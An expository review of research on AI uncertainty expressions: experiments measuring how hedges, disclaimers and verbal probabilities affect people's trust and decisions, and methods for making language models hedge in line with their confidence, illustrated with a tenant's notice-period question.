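A well-placed hedge does no good if readers ignore it. To learn how people respond to hedges, researchers run experiments in which they choose which answers carry one and record what participants believe and do.

Hedges can lower people's trust in a system as a whole, help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or improve their decisions, and any of these effects can occur without the others. Suppose people accept 80% of a system's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If hedges lower both figures to 60%, people trust the system less but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If only the figure for wrong answers falls, they have become better at it. Whether their decisions improve also depends on how often the system is right. When it is usually wrong, people can make better decisions just by distrusting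 all its answers, and when it is almost always right, being able to spot the wrong ones may improve their decisions very little.

### A puzzle with a partner whose work is hidden

The experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* uses a two-player puzzle. A human Helper sees a target pattern made of four pieces. An AI Worker sees 24 similar pieces and has to place the ones the Helper describes. The Helper may ask for the pink spiral when there are two, one turning clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The Helper can't see which one the Worker chose. In the recorded games, the Worker (GPT-4.1) often repeated the Helper's own description, so its reply sounded fine whether or not it had the right piece.

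The 210 participants read recorded games from the Helper's side instead of playing. For each of the Worker's moves, they rated how likely it was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the Worker to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Their choices had no effect on the game. The moves came from early puzzles, in which the Worker was right only 36% of the time.

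Each participant saw one of five versions of the games:

- the Worker's default messages;
- those messages plus a precise description of the piece it had placed;
- the description plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves, and on no right ones;
- the default messages plus a view of the Worker's board;
- the description plus a hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high.

For the third version, the researchers used the answer key to place the hedges, which no real system could do. In the table, a good decision means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one. The last column is calculated from the other two, using the fact that 36% of the moves were right.

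| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default messages | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description and exact hedges | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Default messages and board | 65% | 30% | 68% |
| Description and model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 54% |

With the default messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without expressing any doubt, because someone who had asked for a clockwise spiral could see that the Worker had placed a different piece. Exact hedges lowered acceptance by another 21 points, so they accounted for only about half of the total drop from 78% to 36%.

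Exact hedges also helped people sort right moves from wrong ones about as well as seeing the board did. But the Worker was wrong 64% of the time, so a participant who never accepted a move would have made a good decision 64% of the time. Even with the best hedges, people did only slightly better than this, because they still accepted about half of the Worker's moves.

Exact hedges mostly led people to seek more information. Compared with descriptions alone, they raised the share of responses that asked for an explanation from 8% to 12%, and the share that gave a more specific instruction from 11% to 17%. The share that undid the move rose by less than 3 points.

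The researchers also compared the same moves with and without hedges. Readers accepted the 36 wrong moves that carried an exact hedge 59% of the time when they saw only the description and 34% of the time when the hedge was added, a statistically significant drop. Their acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

None of the right moves in this version had a hedge, so the comparison shows only that hedges on some moves didn't discourage people from following others. To find out whether false alarms do harm, researchers would have to put hedges on some right moves.

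### Hedges from the model's own uncertainty

The fifth version did include false alarms. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 separately how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and measured how widely it spread its probabilities, using entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability the model gives to a piece, and the sum runs over all the pieces. H is zero if the model puts all the probability on one piece, and grows as the model spreads the probability more evenly. The researchers added a hedge whenever H was above 1.34, slightly less than the value for an even split among four pieces. They chose this cutoff so that about half of GPT-4.1's moves would get a hedge, roughly matching how often it was wrong across all the games.

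The next table shows how often people accepted the same moves with and without these hedges. The model's hedges were attached to different moves from the exact hedges, so each set of results needs its own baseline.

| Type of move | Accepted with description alone | Accepted in the version with the model's hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
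| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The hedges made the Worker sound much less confident, but they put people off right moves at least as much as wrong ones. Neither the drop from 57% to 41% nor the overall drop for right moves was significant. The researchers didn't test the fall from 87% to 49% separately, and it is based on only 13 moves, but it is large enough to suggest that a false alarm can be harmful.

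These hedges were placed almost at random, so it isn't surprising that they failed. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all the moves in the experiment. The model's probabilities were no better than chance on the moves in the experiment, with an AUROC of 0.50, but were more informative in the full set of games, where it was 0.65. The experiment is good evidence that badly placed hedges don't help people tell right moves from wrong ones, but it may understate how much hedges based on a model's own uncertainty can help.

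The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Whether these did depends on how much effort it takes not to accept a move. Suppose accepting a wrong move means a loss of 10, and any response other than accepting means a loss of 3. With the acceptance rates above, the average loss is about 4.7 with descriptions alone and 4.6 with the model's hedges. If responses other than accepting mean a loss of 5 instead, the averages are 5.4 and 5.5. Both differences are too small to mean much, but they show how a general loss of trust can help one person and hurt another even when people get no better at telling right moves from wrong ones. Someone who lost 3 by checking a move would have done best to check every move, for an average loss of 3.

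### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges that were placed at random. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine and based on real 2023 answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the answers shown were wrong.

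One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The answers were otherwise the same. The table shows the share of participants' final answers that were correct, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models.

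| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 points, a significant difference. The 4-point gain from impersonal hedges was not significant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites the same experiment as finding no improvement in accuracy, but the experiment's own paper reports one. The confusion may come from that paper's finding that, within the first-person group, people were about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%).

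Even a random hedge could help by reminding participants that the system made mistakes, since they were able to look things up, although it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, 34% reported using their own internet search for hedged answers, compared with 23% for unhedged ones. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong and people without hedges agreed with about 81% of them, almost any extra caution was likely to improve their decisions. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same caution would mostly have wasted their time.

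First-person and impersonal hedges may have worked differently. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% for people who never saw hedges. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made them more careful with all of them. The impersonal group also got 33% right on these questions, and did better only when the wrong answer was hedged (48%). But when the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered their accuracy from 95% to 83%. Because the hedges were random, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out within that group. Kim and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, and each figure depends on only a few questions per person, so the explanation is tentative.

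First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On average, people rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that judged hedges by how much users liked the product might therefore choose the wording that helped users less.

Participants tended to assume that the hedges had a reason, as Grice's account predicts, although the researchers had placed them at random. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, more than half of the 186 people who had seen hedges said that it had trouble answering, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful. The wording influenced the reasons people gave. Those who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely than those who saw "It's not clear" to blame the system's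 own limitations (21% against 7%) and less likely to blame the question or the available information.

Random hedges helped in this experiment, but nearly random ones didn't help in the puzzle study. The most likely reason is that people with medical questions could look up the answer, while people judging the puzzle had only the description of the piece. A hedge can improve decisions just by prompting people to check the answer, but if they have no way to check, hedges need to appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

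### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A developer has no answer key to show which answers need hedges, but can base hedges on the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They define the calibration gap as the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well readers' confidence does. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and its readers can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In their hypothetical example, a model is 46% confident in a wrong answer, but a reader who sees only its explanation is 95% confident in it.

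Across two main experiments, 301 people judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The participants never saw these numbers. Most knew too little about the multiple-choice topics to answer without help, so they had to rely largely on the model's explanations.

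In the first experiment, people saw the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated the models' accuracy, which was only 50% to 63% on the selected questions. In the second, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, in three lengths. According to the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), the wordings were "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". People's confidence fell with each step down in the wording. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence.

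So people can use at least three grades of doubt, which is encouraging for systems meant to serve readers with different thresholds for checking. But Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread fairly evenly across the models' confidence levels. In ordinary use, a model may be confident about most questions, which would leave fewer doubtful answers for hedges to mark. The study also measured probability judgments, so narrower gaps mean better sorting but not necessarily better decisions.

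Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. This complicates comparisons of hedges, because adding a hedge or a reason for doubt makes an answer longer. The puzzle study largely avoided this problem, since its messages with a description averaged about 36 words without hedges and 38 with them. Length therefore can't explain why exact hedges reduced acceptance.

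Helping people tell reliable answers from unreliable ones can also fail to improve their decisions. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Zhang and others found in 2020 that showing a system's confidence made people more likely to accept its high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, because people struggled with the same cases as the system, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one.

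### "Likely" and "75%"

To measure how decisive a phrase sounds, researchers often ask people to translate it into a number. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested whether people who translate a phrase into the expected number also act as if they had been given that number. Their experiment used lottery tickets instead of AI answers.

Each of the 200 participants drew five tickets, one at a time. A winning ticket was worth 200 pence and a losing one nothing. Before each draw, 51 people saw the chance of winning as a number, and 149 saw it as a phrase from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. All participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than the price. The seller received the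 offer, not the price they had named, so they had no reason to exaggerate. One of the five rounds counted for payment.

| Chance of winning | Phrase | Average winnings (pence) | Price with number | Price with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 2 | 75 | 76 |
| 25% | Unlikely | 50 | 98 | 89 |
| 50% | About as likely as not | 100 | 120 | 109 |
| 75% | Likely | 150 | 154 | 140 |
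| 99% | Virtually certain | 198 | 173 | 163 |

People who saw phrases set lower prices for the three most likely wins, possibly because they took the phrases to mean lower probabilities. These differences fall short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p-values of about 0.08 to 0.09). Their interpretations of "likely", for instance, ranged from 25% to 100% and averaged 69%.

Bodenberger and Thommes therefore focused on people who had translated a phrase into a number close to the intended one, and weighted the two groups to make them similar in age and gender. People who understood "likely" as 75% to 80% still set prices about 23 pence lower than people who saw "75%". For "about as likely as not", the difference was about 14 pence. Both differences were significant, but those for the other three phrases were not.

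The researchers' explanation is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% can't be sure the guess is right, and may pay less for the ticket because of this extra doubt. The translations may also have been rough. A participant who typed "75" may have had in mind a range whose middle was lower.

They also argue that words led to less rational decisions when the chance of winning was high, because prices fell further below the average winnings. This is true of "likely", but at 50% the phrase lowered the average price from 120 pence to 109, which was closer to the average winnings. A strong preference for numbers over words would need more evidence, especially as most of the significant effect comes from one phrase.

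If the result carries over to AI answers, two tenants who both put the chance of a one-month notice period at 75% may still act differently. The one who read "probably" may check the contract, while the one who read "75%" goes ahead without checking. Readers can translate a phrase into the right number on average and still act more cautiously than if they had read the number itself. Researchers who want to know how a hedge affects decisions need to observe what readers do as well as ask what number they think the hedge means.

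### A fixed disclaimer and two alternatives

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. Their 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers picked the advice at random from a mix of good and bad.

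A control group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw the same disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice, with instructions to verify the information because the AI might not know their full context. A third group saw red and pink highlights on words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw an argument or calculation without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

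The table covers the LSAT questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Advice to switch from one wrong answer to another counts as harmful.

| Type of advice | Helpful advice followed | Harmful advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

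All three changes reduced how much harmful advice people followed, but only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of helpful to harmful advice followed. The highlights and the missing answers also lowered the share of helpful advice that people followed, though not significantly. With the jars, none of the three improved the ratio. Leaving out the final number reduced the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice, from 91% to 67%.

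The disclaimer's success on the LSAT questions is odd, because the same sentence on every answer can't show which answers are wrong. As with the random hedges in the medical experiment, it may have led people to examine the argument more closely, and some could then see for themselves whether it was sound. The result may also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, counting three definitions of following advice for the jars. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, one result with a p-value of 0.04 is not strong evidence.

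The disclaimer may have lowered people's trust in bad advice and made them slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but it did not clearly improve their final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% afterwards, with no significant difference between any of the changed versions and the control. People would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

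People also misjudged how well they had sorted good advice from bad. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had chosen well. Highlights didn't correct this, though they made people rate the AI as less accurate and less helpful. Word probabilities may be a poor basis for highlights, because a model can give two synonyms similar probabilities even when its confidence in the claim is high.

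### Repeated warnings and named sources

Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer's effect might also wear off through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. They suspect that a fixed disclaimer works best with new users or in short conversations, and propose varying it or showing it only when errors are especially likely. This remains a hypothesis, since each of their participants saw only four pieces of advice. People in the medical experiment saw eight answers, and those who judged models' explanations saw 40. None of these experiments was designed to measure whether a hedge loses its effect with repetition.

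A reader can reasonably learn to skip a warning that comes with every answer, but may then ignore more useful hedges as well.

A reader who finds out after every answer whether it was right would usually need about 15 answers to tell that the difference between the earlier hedge A's error rates (64% with the hedge, 8% without) isn't due to chance. The difference for hedge C (27% and 18%) is smaller and would take about 500 answers to detect. (Both counts are the number of answers at which the expected difference is twice its standard error.) Most readers never find out whether most answers were right, so even a useful hedge might seem like noise to them for a long time.

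These experiments also didn't compare hedges that specify a source of doubt with hedges that don't. The closest evidence comes from the puzzle study, where precise descriptions lowered acceptance of wrong moves about as much as the exact hedges did. A description such as "I placed the counterclockwise spiral" expresses no doubt, but the Helper can check it against the original request. In the medical experiment, some people wrote that the system's uncertainty had prompted them to open the links in its answer or to search for themselves, even though the hedge didn't specify what to look for.

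Researchers could test the effect of hedges directly by giving people the same answers about notice periods with one of three hedges: "probably", "probably, but it depends on when you signed the contract", or "probably, but it depends on whether the flat is furnished". The reason in the third hedge would be false. Researchers could then record what people checked and whether they ended up with the right notice period, to measure the benefit of giving a real source of doubt and the harm of giving an invented one.

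## Attempts to make models hedge informatively

Researchers have tried to make models hedge only the answers that warrant it by changing their instructions, training them, making their claims broader, and separating information stored in the model from information in the text it is given.

### Asking in the prompt

The simplest approach is to ask the model to hedge. *MetaFaith* tested this with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Its basic instruction told the model to hedge "precisely" if it was uncertain. This and three similar instructions raised cMFG, which measures how well a model's wording matches its own confidence, by up to 0.2. No single instruction was best for every model.

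The researchers then tried 12 more elaborate prompts on five of the models. In one they promised the model a reward for honest wording, in another they gave it a shy personality, and in a third they asked it to imagine being a light bulb that dims when unsure. The best of these prompts raised a model's average score by up to 0.08.

MetaFaith itself is a recipe for writing prompts. The researchers describe a strategy to GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes ten prompts that follow it. Any of these can then serve as the standing instructions for the model that answers questions. There are three strategies:

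- Ask the model to reflect on its confidence before answering.
- Tell the model that it is very good at sensing its own uncertainty.
- Tell it the same thing and add a list of phrases with the probabilities people attach to them, such as "almost certain" (0.92), "about even" (0.51) and "unlikely" (0.21).

The table shows cMFG on PopQA. Where there are two figures, they come from prompts by the two writers. For the "phrases only" column, the researchers kept the list and removed the praise.

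| Model | Basic instruction | Phrases only | Praise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Across all ten sets of questions, the full recipe raised a model's average score by up to 0.24 over the basic instruction, with little effect on accuracy. The researchers conclude that the praise is crucial, but either ingredient alone produced at least half of the gain on PopQA. The best score in the table, 0.75, is no higher than blanket hedging can achieve, so the scores can't show that the models place their hedges better.

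*MetaFaith* also reports that methods for making confidence match accuracy can severely reduce faithfulness. With one such method, cMFG was between 0.10 and 0.17. But if every range of confidence contains some answers, even the worst possible wording of single-claim answers scores at least 0.2. The low scores may come from empty ranges or from a change in how the researchers measured confidence, so they are weak evidence that the two goals conflict.

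One of the sample prompts addresses the second test, whether an answer names the source of its doubt. It instructs the model to "identify where your uncertainty originates" and lists lack of knowledge, ambiguous phrasing, insufficient context and conflicting information as possible sources. But the cMFG score doesn't depend on whether the model names a source or whether that source is correct.

A reply can score high for faithfulness without being the most useful one. In an example from the basic instruction, GPT-4o-mini was asked who wrote the screenplay for *Partner* and replied, "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar." Its repeated answers named many other people, and one mentioned a Bollywood film of that name. The answer key lists Bernardo Bertolucci. The reply gets 0.85 for faithfulness because its decisiveness (0.25) is close to the model's confidence (0.10), but "Which film called *Partner*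 do you mean?" would have helped a reader more.

### Training a model to use a scale of hedges

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, builds the hedges in by training. It works like this:

1. Ask the model each of 5,654 questions ten times.
2. Estimate the model's confidence in each answer by comparing it with the other nine.
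3. Look up the phrase for that confidence on a nine-step scale based on how people understand such words. It runs from "impossible" (up to 0.1) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) and "likely" (0.55 to 0.7) to "certain" (above 0.9).
4. Have another model work the phrase into the answer, or simply add a sentence such as "It is likely."
5. Train the original model on the hedged answers.

After training, the model hedges in a single attempt, without the repeated questions. Working the hedging phrase into the answer gave better results than adding a separate sentence. It raised cMFG on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.71 for one model and from about 0.52 to almost 0.8 for two others. OLMo, a 13-billion-parameter model, did nearly as well on two question sets it hadn't trained on (0.76 and 0.77).

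Blanket hedging scores almost as high, so these numbers alone are weak evidence. But the researchers also counted how often OLMo used each phrase, which makes a rough version of the shuffling test possible. On PopQA, 34% of its answers contained "impossible", 20% "almost impossible", 16% "somewhat doubtful" and only 2% "certain". If OLMo had scattered the same phrases over its answers at random, it would have scored about 0.63, taking each phrase to mean the middle of its range. It scored 0.78, so a good part of the result must come from putting the right phrase on the right answer. This comparison is better evidence of informative hedging than any of the scores for prompts.

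The phrases can be very odd, though. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model gave as one answer, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A person would say that only if someone had suggested Michell. The phrase also treats low confidence as evidence that the answer is wrong. A model that gives ten different names in ten attempts has no confidence in any of them, but one may still be right. "I don't know" would be shorter and more accurate. More than half of OLMo's answers on PopQA contained one of the two "impossible" phrases.

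The training also made about 10% of answers less faithful. The largest drops were on questions where OLMo was confident and its original unhedged statement had been fine. In these cases the training added needless hedges, which the fourth test is meant to catch.

### Why the training ignores correctness

FUT is meant to change how the model expresses its beliefs without changing the beliefs, so it never checks whether an answer is right. The researchers think factual accuracy should be handled by the model's earlier training or by a document search. Training on correct answers could teach the model new facts and overwrite its existing beliefs. It would also require an answer key, whereas FUT needs only a list of questions. The model's beliefs mostly survived the tuning. OLMo's accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, and by at most 3.3 points on the other datasets.

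A model trained with FUT can be confidently wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, the model that learned the old tenancy law answers "one month" every time, so FUT would teach it to say, "It is certain that the notice period is one month." This is worse for a tenant with a newer contract than the plain answer was, because the added certainty discourages them from checking.

So FUT helps directly with the fourth test, but helps with the first only to the extent that the model is less confident when it is wrong. Other researchers have instead trained models to hedge based on whether their answers are correct. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* reports that Chaudhry and others (2024) turned estimated probabilities of being right into phrases and trained models to use them, and that Band and others (2024) added reinforcement learning for hedges in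 longer texts. This approach requires known correct answers, but the hedges can then reflect mistakes that the model makes every time.

### A broader claim instead of a hedge

A model can also respond to uncertainty by making a less specific claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) replaces a claim that may be wrong with a broader one that is more likely to be true. In the paper's example, a model unsure of the largest city in the US answers "a coastal city" instead of "possibly Los Angeles".

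One method is to ask the model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. The method starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of closeness to it. At each step, another model writes a claim that covers the answers included so far and excludes the rest. If the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because "2019 or 2020" is easier to express than a set with a gap.

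Jiang and colleagues use a separate set of questions whose answers they know to decide how broad a claim must be. They find what share of the 100 answers a claim must cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. A statistical test guarantees that the error rate will probably stay below that limit for similar questions.

Suppose the tenant finds the contract and asks when the law changed. The table uses invented numbers to show how a model's answer might widen from an exact date to a decade and beyond. The last column lists the contracts whose notice period the claim would settle, if true.

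| Claim | Answers covered, out of 100 | Settles the period for contracts signed |
|---|---|---|
| "On 1 July 2019" | 30 | On any date |
| "In 2019" | 45 | Outside 2019 |
| "In 2018 or 2019" | 65 | Outside those two years |
| "In the 2010s" | 92 | Before 2010 or after 2019 |
| "Since 2000" | 100 | Before 2000 |

For a tenant who signed in 2005, "in the 2010s" is an excellent answer. It is much less likely to be wrong than an exact date, and every date in that decade leads to the same notice period. "Probably on 1 July 2019" would be worse, because it suggests a doubt that makes no difference to this tenant.

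A tenant who signed in 2017 can't use the answer "in the 2010s", because the law might have changed before or after they signed. "Probably on 1 July 2019" would at least favor one month. A broader claim is therefore useful to a reader as long as every possibility it leaves open calls for the same action. "Since 2000" is useless to almost everyone, although it is the safest claim in the table.

The answer "in the 2010s, probably 2019" would be useful to both tenants. As with "around 20", including the most likely value gives the reader information that a range alone does not.

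Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model beat GPT-4o's 38.2% accuracy by giving broad answers. The comparison makes the small model look better than it is, because the grader accepted any relevant claim that was consistent with the right answer. For example, when the model was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, both "Kiev" and "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" were wrong. Removing "central or eastern" made the second answer correct, but it was still too vague to help much in finding the birthplace.

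They also measured how much information the broader claims lose by scoring how surprising each claim is given the question. The score fell steadily as the claims widened. When they simply told the model to rewrite its answer until it was sure enough, the claims quickly became uninformative, so the careful widening seems worthwhile. It takes a lot of computation, but a model trained on 3,770 of the rewrites learned to broaden the claims in short biographies on request.

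As with other vague answers, only the third test can show whether a broad claim is useful, and that test depends on a decision the model may have no information about. The guarantee doesn't help either, since it covers the average over many questions and readers can't use it to tell which claims to doubt.

### What the document says and what the model remembers

Many systems look up documents before they answer. In May 2024, a search engine displayed an answer recommending glue in pizza sauce, based on a joke from a forum. *Don't Pick a Winner* uses this case to argue that a model should report information from retrieved documents separately from what it learned in training, in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."

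Before answering, the model writes short factual notes from memory, such as one disputing a claim in the document. It does this six times, because facts it has learned are more likely to recur than guesses. A small trained program then estimates how likely each note is to be true. Each note goes back to the model with one of three labels: "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".

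The researchers tested this by giving models the same question with correct, missing, wrong or contradictory facts. When the facts were wrong, a Qwen model that simply read them correctly answered 8% of the questions it could answer from memory. With the notes, it correctly answered 67%. For a smaller Llama model, the figure rose from 12% to 32%.

This does well on the second test because the reader sees where the doubt comes from. Suppose the tenant uploads a leaflet about renting, and the model answers, "According to the leaflet, two months for newer contracts. As far as I know, one month." The tenant learns that one of the two is wrong or out of date, and the date on the leaflet may show which.

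The conflict alone doesn't show which source is right. The researchers measured how far a document shifted Llama's predictions for its next word. When the document was wrong, the shift was about as large whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). A system that only reports "my sources disagree" gives readers a reason to check but doesn't help them decide which side to trust.

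To choose a side, the system needs to know how often its documents are right, which the user can tell it. Suppose it was set up for documents that are right 25% of the time, and it gives the document's answer a 50% chance of being right. If the user says that these documents are right 75% of the time, the odds that a document is right, before considering the specific question, rise from 1:3 to 3:1. That is a factor of nine, which raises the chance that this document's answer is right from 50% to 90%. The tenant might reasonably give the 75% figure for a government leaflet, but not for a forum post.

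The method helps little when the model knows nothing useful. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time when answering from memory. Its score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 2.0 with the full system and 11.4 when it simply read the documents. The same may well apply to tenants' questions about their own contracts.

Doubt can also come from conflicts within the model's own reasoning. According to the paper on FUT, Xu and others (2024) trained models on summaries of the disagreements between several chains of reasoning. Such a summary could show the reader which step to check, unlike a count of agreeing answers.

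### What an unmarked answer means

Among Qwen's "as far as I know" statements, those without any words for confidence or doubt were right 58.7% of the time, compared with 79.9% for "I am confident" and 41.7% for "I believe". Most readers would not expect statements without such words to fall between the other two.

About four in ten of Qwen's plain statements were wrong. A reader who checks any answer with at least a 30% chance of being wrong would therefore need to check every answer not marked as confident, including the 67% of answers that had no mark.

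The model had instructions to use hedges that matched its notes, so it may have wrongly left the hedge out of many of the unmarked answers. If so, readers can infer little about the model's doubt from a missing hedge. Developers could fix this by requiring a confidence phrase on every answer, as FUT does, or by having the model omit the phrase only above a stated level of confidence. The second option is more pleasant to read, but it works only if the model follows the rule and readers know it.

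### A scoring rule that chooses the words

The labels on the notes come from a formula related to the Brier score. If a note has probability p of being true and the system expresses it with confidence c, the expected reward is

p × U × (1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p) × λ × c²

Here U is how much a true note is worth and λ is the penalty for a false one. The reward is highest when

c = pU / (pU + (1 − p)λ)

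If U and λ are equal, the best choice is c = p, so the system does best to state its real confidence. But *Don't Pick a Winner* sets λ to 1 and U to 2 for notes that help answer the question, and to 0.25 for other true notes. With the cutoffs for the three labels (0.8 and 0.5), the same words then stand for very different probabilities:

| Label | Chance of being true, if clearly useful | Chance of being true, if clearly peripheral |
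|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" | At least 67% | At least 94% |
| "I believe" | 33% to 67% | 80% to 94% |
| "I am not sure, but possibly" | Below 33% | Below 80% |

A useful note can be labelled "I believe" even when it is more likely false than true, because a helpful fact is worth mentioning even at some risk of being wrong. But the label mixes how likely a claim is with how much it matters, much as strong advice to see a doctor reflects both how likely an illness is and how serious it would be. A person who took "I am confident" to mean 90% would be misled. Stating the two separately, as in "This is important if true, but I'm only 60% sure", would avoid the problem.

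The labels did help. When the researchers marked every note as confident, the system's score fell by 7 points with Qwen and 9 with Llama. But the labels helped the language model write its answer, rather than helping a human reader. The researchers also used the formula only to choose labels, not to train the language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers rewarded a model's prose in this way.

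### The same question, four ways

The table shows what each approach would ideally do with the tenant's original question. One model learned the old law and always answers "one month", which is wrong for this tenant. The other answers "one month" 60% of the time and "two months" the other 40%.

| Approach | Always "one month" | Wavers between one and two |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a list of phrases | "Almost certainly one month" | "Better than even that it's one month" |
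| FUT | "It is certain that it's one month" | "It is likely that it's one month" |
| Broader claim | "One month" | "One or two months" |
| Separate sources, with a current leaflet | "The leaflet says two months for newer contracts. I am confident it's one." | "The leaflet says two months for newer contracts. I believe it's one." |

The first three approaches look for doubt in the model's own answers, so they work well only for the model that wavers. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, even the guarantee for broader claims can't help the tenant, because there is no second answer to widen the claim with. The leaflet reveals the mistake because it comes from outside the model. For the model that wavers, "one or two months" is probably the most useful answer it can give without a document, because two months' notice is always safe.

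Only *MetaFaith* reports a test with people, and they were three graduate students who work on language models. For each of 120 examples, they saw three answers written with the basic instruction and three written with a MetaFaith prompt, and chose the set that conveyed the model's confidence more helpfully. They chose the MetaFaith set 83% of the time. Because they saw three answers together, the students could check whether the model hedged where it contradicted itself, which someone who gets one answer can't do. They also didn't have to act on any of the answers.

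Jiang and colleagues used no outside participants. One of them checked 53 of the broader claims by marking which of the original answers each one allowed, and the marks mostly agreed with the intended sets (precision 0.81, recall 0.91). The claims therefore probably mean what they should, but this check doesn't show whether readers would find a claim like "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" worth reading.
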